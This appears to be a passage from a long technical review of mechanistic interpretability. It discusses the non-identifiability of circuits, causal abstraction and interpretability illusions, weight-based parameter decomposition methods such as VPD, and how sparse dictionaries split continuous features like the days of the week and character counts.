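These toy networks differ greatly from language models. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales needs to show why. They also trained a somewhat larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits, so if the earlier layers have any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

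Simplicity may not be enough to choose between explanations. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it needs one more node. They suggest a stricter test could require a causal justification for leaving out parts of the network. Researchers could instead accept several explanations if each is useful for prediction or control, but they would then have to give up the claim to have found the network's units.

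### When the map does the work

The rotation in distributed alignment search is a restriction, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it. Some networks may store variables in curved or otherwise nonlinear ways, which a rotation would miss. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens without the restriction. They allowed any invertible map from a layer's activations to new coordinates, and proved that any network then matches any algorithm for its task under five assumptions:

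- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite, as with texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every possible output can result from some activation in each layer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The assumptions are fairly mild. The second, for example, almost always holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

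The result is less surprising given how much such a map can do. Every input has its own activation, so the map can treat each input separately and set the chosen coordinate to whatever value the algorithm requires. If a swap creates a combination of coordinates that no input produces, the map can send it back to any activation that gives the right output. In effect, the map is a lookup table that carries out the algorithm, while the network only has to give each input a distinct activation and be able to produce every output.

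The theorem shows that such a map exists but not that it can be found, so Sutter and colleagues also trained nonlinear maps. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and the task was to identify indirect objects. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the two names appeared in the same order in both halves of the sentence. With a sufficiently complex map, interchange accuracy was almost perfect even for models with random weights, which could not do the task. These models violate the fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

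With linear maps, by contrast, accuracy in the 410-million-parameter model rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, and was nearly perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps for this reason. This leaves them with a dilemma, because a simple map may miss variables that the network uses, while a complex one may supply variables that it doesn't use.

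When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another set, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general variable for their order.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that with unrestricted maps, every suitable network implements every algorithm. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar worry decades earlier, arguing that loose definitions of computation make claims about what a system computes trivial. But Geiger and colleagues distinguish implementing an algorithm from being explained by it, and generalisation is central to their reply. A good explanation should predict what a system will do on new inputs or after further training. For example, a child who compares shapes and faces using a general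 idea of sameness should also be able to compare arrows.

They point to experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model could handle altered versions of a task, such as one that gave a price in Turkish lira. They expect the appropriate restriction on the maps to vary between systems and tasks, and don't claim that linear maps are always right.

### Dormant pathways

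Even a single direction can pass a causal test for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden neurons have activations (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The third neuron carries the signal. The first varies with x but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it is always zero.

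With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, swapping only the direction halfway between the first two neurons changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping the third neuron instead would give the same output. The difference in the disconnected neuron has activated the dormant one, creating a pathway that the network never uses on its own.

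Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between the real direction and the supposedly illusory one is partly a matter of notation in this toy network. The network has no nonlinearity, so a change of basis can make the second direction play the role of the first. They argue that this defence of the illusory direction is much less plausible in a transformer, where the change of basis would have to mix the activations of different components.

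They looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, using distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names in the indirect-object task. They searched the residual stream and an MLP block that Wang and colleagues had not found important. The table shows how much each swap reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names, as a percentage of the original difference, and how often the model then predicted the wrong name. Swaps should reduce the difference because they give the model the opposite order.

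| What they swapped | Fall in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

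In the MLP block, the learned direction had a large effect, although swapping the entire block had almost none. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that could not influence the output by itself, most of the effect disappeared. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check, and they treat it as a real representation of name order.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition would also count intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. A variable can be real even if later layers partly ignore the direction it lies along. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Méloux and colleagues read the dispute as partly about aims, since a direction that reliably controls the output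 can be useful even if it misrepresents the mechanism. But individuating units requires getting the mechanism right, so Makelov and colleagues' worry remains.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) suggests comparing each learned swap with a swap of the whole activation at the same place. The MLP direction looks suspicious because it had a larger effect than the whole swap, but so did the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept. A larger effect therefore doesn't prove that a pathway is dormant. Checking for unusually large activations wouldn't prove it either, because a swap along one direction never changes an activation by more than a swap of the whole activation would.

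### Unrelated directions in normal use

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a map can create a false unit without a dormant pathway, by joining two directions that the network uses for unrelated purposes. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and the other changes the output. For example, one direction might record whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman, while another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A map can combine them so that swapping the subject's gender changes the verb's number, even though English has no such rule and a competent model doesn't follow one.

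In Pythia-1B, they found a map that did this on sentences not used in training. The map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, adding an invertible linear map of two coordinates. They also proved that linear maps can always create such a feature if the two directions separate their cases clearly enough, and that rotations can too under stricter conditions.

Some false variables are more plausible than a rule linking gender to verb number. To add 27 and 64, we carry a one from the units to the tens. Swapping in the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues found a two-dimensional subspace in Llama 3.1 8B where such swaps produced the expected changes. Yet when they removed this subspace, accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. If the model had relied on the subspace for carrying, accuracy should have fallen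 much further.

Removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy at 99.12 per cent on average, so the subspace may have had a small role. The researchers acknowledge that self-repair could also hide a larger role. The layout of the activations gives them further evidence. For a real variable, such as the number of a sentence's subject, ordinary inputs already lie in the region that produces their own output. For the supposed carry variable, ordinary inputs with and without a carry all lay in a region where the model's answer stayed the same. Only the swap moved them into regions where the answer changed by ten.

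### What the causal test needs

Interchange accuracy should therefore be one requirement among several. Researchers also need to choose the permitted maps before seeing the results and try the same search on a network with random weights. The random-network control is worthwhile even for rotations, because Geiger and colleagues' original search did no better than chance in small random networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. Another useful control is to search for a rule that the network can't plausibly follow, such as the one linking gender to verb number.

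The test inputs should also differ systematically from those used to find the map. New sentences with the same names are not enough, as the failure on unfamiliar names shows. But generalisation doesn't rule out every false unit, since the gender map also worked on new sentences. Researchers also need evidence that the network uses the candidate unit when nobody intervenes. They can remove the unit, check whether its effect depends on a part that later layers don't use, and check where ordinary activations lie.

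Passing all these tests would show that a network uses a variable, but not that the variable is a single unit. The subspace in BERT affected the model's answers and still divided into two words. Researchers should try to split each unit and test rival algorithms. Joshi and colleagues recommend that they also state which explanations they can't distinguish with their evidence. Sometimes several explanations will remain. For example, XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are no new cases on which to test the thousands of explanations that Méloux and colleagues found.

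## Can the weights be divided into mechanisms?

A flexible map from activations to an algorithm can introduce variables that the network doesn't use. Parameter decomposition makes this error less likely because its units are parts of the network's weights and must add up to the full set. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the most recent of the three main methods, says weights are also worth studying because reading activations doesn't immediately explain the computations that produced them.

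Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They treat all of a network's weights as one long vector. A portion of the weights is another vector in the same space and can include weights from several neurons, attention heads or layers. Suppose a network has a single mechanism for the fact that the sky is blue, spread across neurons in different layers. Braun and colleagues argue that one vector in this space then stores the fact. The network needs that vector whenever it uses the fact, and researchers should be able to remove it on any other input without changing the output.

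They set three requirements for a good division into components:

- The components add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Each component is as simple as possible. Otherwise the whole network could count as one component.

The requirement to use few components can favour one division of a matrix over another. Suppose a matrix copies two numbers, a and b, to the next layer. We can divide it into a part that copies a and a part that copies b, or into a part that outputs the average, (a + b)/2, in both places and a part that outputs (a − b)/2 in one place and (b − a)/2 in the other. Both pairs add up to the same matrix. If a and b are rarely both present, the first division usually needs only one part, while the second usually needs two. If a and b are always present, both divisions nearly always need both parts, so the requirement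 doesn't favour either.

### From whole vectors to rank-one pieces

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, starts with a set of components that are each as large as the whole network. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, and keeps the k components with the largest effects. Training then adjusts the components so that these k alone reproduce the network's output, while all the components sum to the network's weights. A penalty also discourages components from using more directions than necessary.

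The researchers tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. One stored more features than it had dimensions, another computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, and the third spread its functions over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms in all three, with small errors.

The method was impractical for larger networks. Each component took up as much memory as the network itself, and the method worked only for a narrow range of settings, including k, whose correct value nobody knows in advance for a real network. The gradients it uses can also give poor estimates, as they can in searches for circuits.

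*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed these problems by dividing each weight matrix separately into rank-one matrices called subcomponents. Each subcomponent has a reading direction v and a writing direction u. Given an activation x, it adds u to the output, scaled by how far x extends along v. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A mechanism that spans several matrices has to be reassembled by grouping subcomponents.

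They also replaced the gradients and the fixed k with an auxiliary network that predicts a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, for every subcomponent on every input. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, so a subcomponent with g = 1 is unchanged, while one with g = 0 may be removed completely, partly or not at all. Training penalises both high importance values and changes in the network's output, so g should stay high only where the output depends on the subcomponent. This method recovered the mechanisms in all three earlier toy networks and in two harder ones where the attribution-based method failed.

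*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes another version of this idea, called local loss landscape decomposition. This method also looks for rarely used directions in the weights, but finds them by reconstructing each input's gradient rather than the weights themselves.

### Removable in any combination

Random removals seldom hit on the worst combination. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the removals that do the most damage. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as

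W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. On each input, it multiplies every subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is between 0 and 1. Sometimes r is random and sometimes the adversary chooses it. The leftover Δ always has an importance of zero, so the network must also work without it. Training keeps the output close to the original under both kinds of removal, while keeping the importance values and Δ small.

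The removals have to be harmless in any combination, not just all at once. Suppose two components add 5 and −5 to a word's score. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removed all the supposedly unimportant components together would let us discard the pair. But removing only one changes the score by 5, so both count as important on that input under VPD. We need the pair to describe how the network arrives at its behaviour, though not to describe the behaviour itself.

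The same demand rules out a lookup table. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, 2, and the data contain three different inputs. We could give each input its own component with a weight of 2, plus a leftover component of −4 to keep the total at 2. Each input would then need only its own component to give the right output, but the three components are copies of one mechanism. On any input, the other components count as unimportant, so the adversary may keep one of the other copies and remove the rest. The network then multiplies by 4 instead of 2, so the decomposition fails.

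Bushnaq and colleagues describe a version of this table that anyone could build for any network without looking inside it, with one component per training example. They argue that the strict demand also allows explanations to be combined. If one set of components is enough for one input and another is enough for a second, the two sets together should give approximately the right output on both inputs.

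But the demand can be too strict, because unused mechanisms in a network with superposition may still add a little noise. Suppose 1,000 of them each add or subtract 0.01. Most of the noise cancels out, usually leaving a total of around 0.3. An adversary that removed only the ones that subtract would leave a total of about 5, enough to change the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues would not want to call all 1,000 important for this reason. When they evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same values of r for every text in a batch, so that it can't tailor them to the noise in one text. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness to require.

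The importance penalty alone would not separate two mechanisms that fit into one subcomponent. If one mechanism is needed at 25 positions in a text and the other at 25 different positions, the total importance is 50 whether they share a subcomponent or not. VPD therefore adds a penalty of n × log₂(1 + n) for a subcomponent used n times, which grows slightly faster than n. The penalty is 284 for one subcomponent used 50 times and 235 in total for two used 25 times each, so training favours the split.

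VPD should not have the rescaling problem that affected the normalised cut. When a neuron's weights are rescaled, the subcomponents can change in the same proportions, and removing any of them then has the same effect on the output as before.

### Dividing a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 of these were alive, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. On average, 205 were in use at each position in the text, about 2 per cent of those alive.

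Many of the subcomponents had recognisable roles. For example, one in the second layer's attention block responded to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but was usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" came before the verb. Some were less specific, such as an MLP subcomponent that was active on female names and text about women, but also in various scientific contexts.

Every query and key subcomponent that the researchers examined in that block had weights in more than one attention head. This is only weak evidence that the heads share a computation, so the researchers also removed subcomponents one at a time. Removing one query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that normally attended to them strongly, while removing any other made no distinguishable difference. By this criterion, attention to recent tokens is a mechanism that several heads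 share, and a circuit made of whole heads would not isolate it.

However, that query subcomponent was important on 97 per cent of tokens, and its main partner among the key subcomponents was important on nearly all of them. As the example with a and b showed, the method has little basis for dividing units that are always in use. In the forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a commenter concedes that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if all of them were used at every position. We therefore can't tell from this result whether attention to recent tokens is one mechanism or several that always run together.

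The adversary made a large difference when the researchers looked for the subcomponents behind a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Keeping only six subcomponents raised this to 0.895. But when the adversary chose which other subcomponents to keep alongside these six, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that took the adversary into account kept 150 subcomponents, and with these the adversary could lower the probability only to 0.443. The six subcomponents promote "her", but they don't suppress the parts of the model that promote other words. Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits have the same weakness, because researchers usually test them by removing everything else at once.

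The researchers also edited the model by changing the writing direction of a subcomponent that was active on the first character of emoticons. They wanted the model to complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o". The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples was more effective and had fewer side effects. They had picked this task because the model seemed to have subcomponents devoted to it.

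### How much of the model is explained?

A good decomposition should predict text about as well as the original model when it uses only the subcomponents it marks as important. Any shortfall can be expressed as the percentage of its training that the original model had completed when it predicted equally well. This figure was 82 per cent with all the subcomponents in place but without Δ, 27 per cent with random removals, and between 8 and 12 per cent when the importance values were used to decide what to keep. These percentages exaggerate the loss in one respect, because most of a model's improvement comes early in training. The prediction error rose from 2.71 to between 2.84 and 3.02. Even so, the method marks as unimportant some subcomponents that the model uses.

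The gap is larger with the adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical, to measure how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones. The divergence was 0.83 after the adversary had taken 20 steps to improve its choices, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Some of this may be the harmless noise described above, but the researchers suspect that much greater robustness is possible. The method trains units to be removable in any combination, but the units it has found so far do not have this property.

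VPD's advantage over transcoders also depends on how the transcoders are trained. The researchers replaced all four MLP blocks with each method's reconstruction. When each method was trained in its usual way, the model predicted text better with VPD for a given number of active parts, under three different ways of counting them. But VPD learns from the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to reproduce each block's activations. When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD's advantage disappeared. In one setting, the best transcoders with 16 active latents per layer increased the prediction error by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

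VPD did give more consistent results. The transcoders in that setting had learned from the original model's activations. When each one instead received activations that earlier transcoders had altered, they increased the error by about 3. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every version of the test. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained on the final output learn to compensate for a particular pattern of errors, which can improve their scores without making them more faithful to the model.

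### Stable numbers, unstable units

Sparse dictionaries tend to divide features more finely as they grow. To see whether VPD does the same, the researchers ran it with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. For this test, they counted a subcomponent as alive if it was active at least once per million tokens. The number alive stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 at all four sizes. Accuracy and the number of subcomponents in use at each position also stayed about the same. The number of live transcoder latents, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

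They also looked for splitting directly, by counting how often a unit in a small decomposition had more than one close match in a large one. This was true of 57 per cent of transcoder latents but only 2.7 per cent of VPD subcomponents. The VPD figure is weaker evidence against splitting than it seems, because a subcomponent with no close match also counts as unsplit, and VPD's subcomponents often change from one run to the next.

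The table shows how much they change, measured by the average similarity between each unit in one run and the closest unit in a run with a different seed.

| Units | Average similarity to best match |
|---|---|
| VPD, writing directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, reading directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.35 |
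| Transcoders trained on activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on activations | 0.61 |

Before training, VPD's directions scored about 0.13 and its whole subcomponents 0.01, so the agreement after training is well above chance. It is still low for a method meant to find the network's own mechanisms, and much lower than for transcoders trained in the usual way. The number of units therefore seems more reproducible than the units themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a single correct decomposition has to exist. They suggest that there may be a space of equally good ones, and that faithfulness to the mechanism matters more than agreement between seeds. But if two different divisions are equally faithful, faithfulness alone doesn't determine the units.

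The number of mechanisms is less settled than the number of subcomponents. To find mechanisms that span several matrices, VPD groups subcomponents that tend to be important together. A setting called α determines how much it costs to put more of them in one group. Bushnaq and colleagues give a rule for two equally common subcomponents among k groups: merging them pays if

α < ½ log₂(k) × p/(1 − p)

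where p is the probability that one is important when the other is. With 10,000 groups, two subcomponents that occur together half the time merge if α is below about 6.6, and two that occur together 90 per cent of the time merge if it is below about 60. The researchers did not tune α carefully, and mostly studied ungrouped subcomponents.

More broadly, nobody has a principled measure of how simple a component is. VPD approximates simplicity by using rank-one matrices and penalising frequent use, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no reason to think these are the best choices. A different measure could lead to a different division of the same weights.

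### Larger models and narrower targets

VPD's developers called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in a post narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). An outside test gives reasons for doubt. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three larger models and compared it with a transcoder and with the paper's own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which uses a sparse autoencoder to decide when each component is active.

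In their test of interpretability, a language model saw four texts that activated one component and one that activated another, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20. In a second test, they removed the components that seemed to affect a chosen SAE latent most and measured how far the change was confined to that latent. The table gives this result relative to removing random components, so a score of 1 is no better than random.

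| Method | Odd one out: GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B | Editing: GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

VPD's results on the two larger models are poor, but they may reflect unsuccessful training more than a faulty criterion. Cao and colleagues gave the sparsity penalty the same weight in all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues warn that this setting is sensitive and often needs tuning. In Gemma, the VPD components also fired on many of the same tokens as one another, so training had hardly separated them. Cao and colleagues also tried a version that adjusted the penalty automatically, but report that it did not change their conclusions. The editing test also favours the other two methods, because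 it scores edits by their effects on SAE latents, and both methods use the same kind of sparse encoder as the SAE.

Cao and colleagues correctly argue that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions and that the weights alone can't show which one the model uses. VPD also uses evidence from real text, on which it tests every removal. Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder can be written as a set of rank-one components, each with a reading direction from its encoder and a writing direction from its decoder. VPD's units have the same shape, but VPD trains them to add up to the original weights and to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues left both conditions out of ASPD because adding them to VPD or to the transcoder gave mixed or worse results, so ASPD's components don't have to be parts of the original weights.

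In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) look only for the subcomponents that the model needs for chosen inputs, and leave everything else undecomposed in one large remainder. Sharkey also worked on the three methods described above. Their simplest target was two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers complete with "np" and "pd". Two runs with different seeds on the same four-layer transformer agreed strongly, especially on the reading directions. When the researchers decomposed the model for each line separately, 69 of the 77 subcomponents from the joint decomposition reappeared.

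They then repeated the task in a transformer with 12 layers and found 248 subcomponents. Some affected only one of the two completions, and removing these suppressed that completion with almost no effect on other text. They also swapped the writing directions of two pairs of subcomponents, after which the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". This is good evidence that the subcomponents are specific to a function, because their training did not involve swaps.

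Broader abilities were harder to isolate. Vigouroux and Sharkey found 1,638 subcomponents that the four-layer model needs for CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. Running the model with only these subcomponents kept its CSS predictions fairly close to the original but ruined its predictions for other languages. Yet the researchers couldn't remove the model's knowledge of CSS by deleting all 1,638, because the model also uses many of them for other kinds of text.

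The targeted method, like a search for circuits, could miss a duplicate mechanism, because training can keep one copy as a set of subcomponents and leave the other in the remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey note that decompositions of whole models may have the same problem, and that nobody has solved it for either method.

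## When does a list of discrete units mislead?

Sparse dictionaries, circuit searches and parameter decomposition all return a list of parts, whatever the network is like. The list can mislead if the network stores a quantity that varies continuously, combines two pieces of information by multiplying them, or spreads a computation over many parts that each contribute little. These methods may still score well in such cases.

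### A circle cut into arcs

Suppose a network stores the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, like the tip of an hour hand. An SAE has to describe this circle with straight directions. Give it k latents, spaced evenly around the circle, and let only one be active at a time, at any non-negative strength. The best choice is the latent nearest to the point. If the angle between them is φ, the best strength is cos φ, which leaves a squared error of sin²φ. The angle is never more than π/k, so averaging over the circle gives

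mean squared error = 1/2 − sin(2π/k)/(4π/k)

| Latents (k) | Mean squared error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 81.8% |
| 8 | 0.050 | 95.0% |
| 16 | 0.013 | 98.7% |
| 32 | 0.003 | 99.7% |

The dictionary of 16 latents is better than the dictionary of eight by the usual measure, but it represents no new variable. It divides the same circle into narrower arcs, so counting latents gives 16 units where the network has one. The arcs' position is also arbitrary, because rotating all the latents by the same angle leaves the error unchanged. This may be one reason the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues studied covered the same subspace in every run.

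Even when two latents can be active at once, adding more latents still lowers the L1 penalty. Four latents at right angles can reconstruct every point exactly, with an average penalty of 1.27 before multiplying by λ. The penalty falls to 1.05 with eight latents and to 1.01 with 16.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as latents were added, until there were dozens. They worry that large dictionaries may use their latents to represent common feature manifolds (features whose values form a curve or surface) instead of rare features. In one simulation with a single feature manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

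That simulation assumed that extra latents reduce the error on the curved feature slowly. On the circle, doubling the number of latents, k, cuts the error to about a quarter, so adding more soon helps very little. On a surface with D dimensions, the error falls roughly as k^(−2/D), so with 10 dimensions, doubling k would cut it by only about 13 per cent. The problem also disappeared when Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in their distance from the centre. The SAEs then stopped dividing the shape into arcs, and the loss levelled off early. Michaud and colleagues don't know which case real networks resemble.

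### Days of the week

The best-known circular features in language models are the days of the week and the months. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found them in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping SAE latents with similar directions. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent. A circle can't be split this way, because its two coordinates usually occur together and knowing one narrows the other to at most two values.

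To test whether models use these circles, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They found a plane in which the days form a circle, moved the activation to another day's position in that plane, and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to do this arithmetic.

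It is less clear whether the positions between the days of the week mean anything. Engels and colleagues noticed that the days were at seven separate points on a circle, with nothing between them. But phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave further evidence for continuity, using Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week. When they moved an activation along this curve, the model's most likely answer changed smoothly from one day to the next. When they moved it in a straight line instead, the answer jumped between non-adjacent days.

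Later experiments on the same model point to seven separate states. Wurgaft and colleagues had intervened at layer 28, close to the output. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) instead moved the activation along the curve at layer 2, and the output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days.

The gaps also showed little sign of representing the time of day. Mentioning a time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. In prompts about when a train leaves, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. The gaps did not represent uncertainty either. When a prompt was ambiguous between two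 days, activations stayed close to one day's direction and moved towards the centre.

A list of seven items is a reasonable description of this feature, as long as we treat them as values of one variable. Listing them as seven unrelated features would omit that they share a plane and are arranged in calendar order.

The shape also doesn't show how the model calculates with the feature. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition to find the month six months after August, rather than rotating halfway round a circle of months. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. They identified the subspaces that hold the result and copied their contents from the problem "6+8=" into questions about months. The model then answered "February" about as often as it answers such questions correctly. Copying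 in the other direction made an addition problem produce 14, or sometimes 114.

### Counting characters

A stronger example of a continuous variable comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. To predict when a line will end in fixed-width text, the model has to track the number of characters since the last line break. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variance.

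A sparse dictionary divided this curve among 10 latents with overlapping ranges. For example, one fired at counts of about 35 to 55 and another at about 45 to 65. For most counts, two latents were active at once, and their relative strengths showed where the count lay between them.

Interventions confirmed that the model uses this subspace. Removing it greatly increased the prediction error only when the next token was a line break. In a prompt with 42 characters on the current line, the researchers replaced the part of the activation inside the subspace with the average for a different character count, which changed whether the model broke the line.

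Unlike the days of the week, neighbouring counts do not seem to be separate states. Probes trained to read the count had a typical error of about 5, so the model's activations do not cleanly distinguish 42 from 43. A single direction can explain 98.5 per cent of the variance in the count, but that doesn't mean the model stores the count along a line. A curve through several dimensions can keep the counts further apart than a line can, without making some activations much larger than others.

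The curve also makes the next step easier to understand. The model has a similar curve for line width. One attention head rotates the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the head attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. To describe this with latents, we would need a separate interaction for every pairing of a count latent with a width latent. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra work a "complexity tax".

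They also report evidence that the arcs are not always arbitrary. The same count latents appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, although some split by line width.

### Do dictionaries recover the curve?

In principle, an SAE could represent a whole curve with a few latents that span its subspace and are active together. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues call this capture in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). They contrast it with shattering, in which each latent covers its own section of the curve and hardly any fire together, and dilution, in which many latents overlap but no small group is enough to represent the whole curve.

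They trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and examined those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. None captured the curves compactly. The reconstruction of each curve kept improving as they added latents, well beyond the number of dimensions the curve occupied. For calendar years, the SAEs preserved the curve, but no single latent revealed it. Most SAEs had some latents for the decade and others that fired on years with the same last digit.

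Researchers can sometimes regroup the latents that represent a single curve. Bhalla and colleagues estimated how strongly each latent's activity raises or lowers the chance that another is active, after accounting for the rest of the dictionary. These links tend to be positive between latents that span a curve together and negative between latents that each cover a different part of it. In a test with colours, days and temperatures, the links grouped the latents correctly, while similarity of direction did not. The method also found a group of latents that seems to represent the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. The researchers regard the method as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the links less clear.

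### Words and their roles

A list of features can also fail to record how features are combined. If a model represents "cats" as (2, 1) and "dogs" as (0, 3), adding them gives (2, 4) for both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". Adding directions for "subject" and "object" does not distinguish the sentences, because both contain both roles. A dictionary with one latent for each word and each role would activate the same latents for both sentences.

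A tensor product solves this by multiplying every number in a word's vector by every number in its role's vector. Let "subject" be (1, 1) and "object" be (1, −1). The product of "cats" and "subject" is a small matrix with rows (2, 2) and (1, 1), and the product of "dogs" and "object" has rows (0, 0) and (3, −3). We add the products to represent the sentence, leaving out the verb because it is the same in both:

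- "Cats chase dogs" has rows (2, 2) and (4, −2).
- "Dogs chase cats" has rows (2, −2) and (4, 2).

Multiplying each matrix by (1, 1) and dividing by 2 gives the subject. The result is (2, 1), or "cats", for the first matrix and (0, 3), or "dogs", for the second. Linguists and cognitive scientists call the words fillers, and the unit here is a filler bound to its role.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* tests whether trained networks store information as sums of products of filler and role vectors. The researchers propose a set of fillers and roles, then learn their vectors and a linear map so that the resulting sums match the network's activations. They then replace the real activations with these approximations and check whether the network still gives the right answers.

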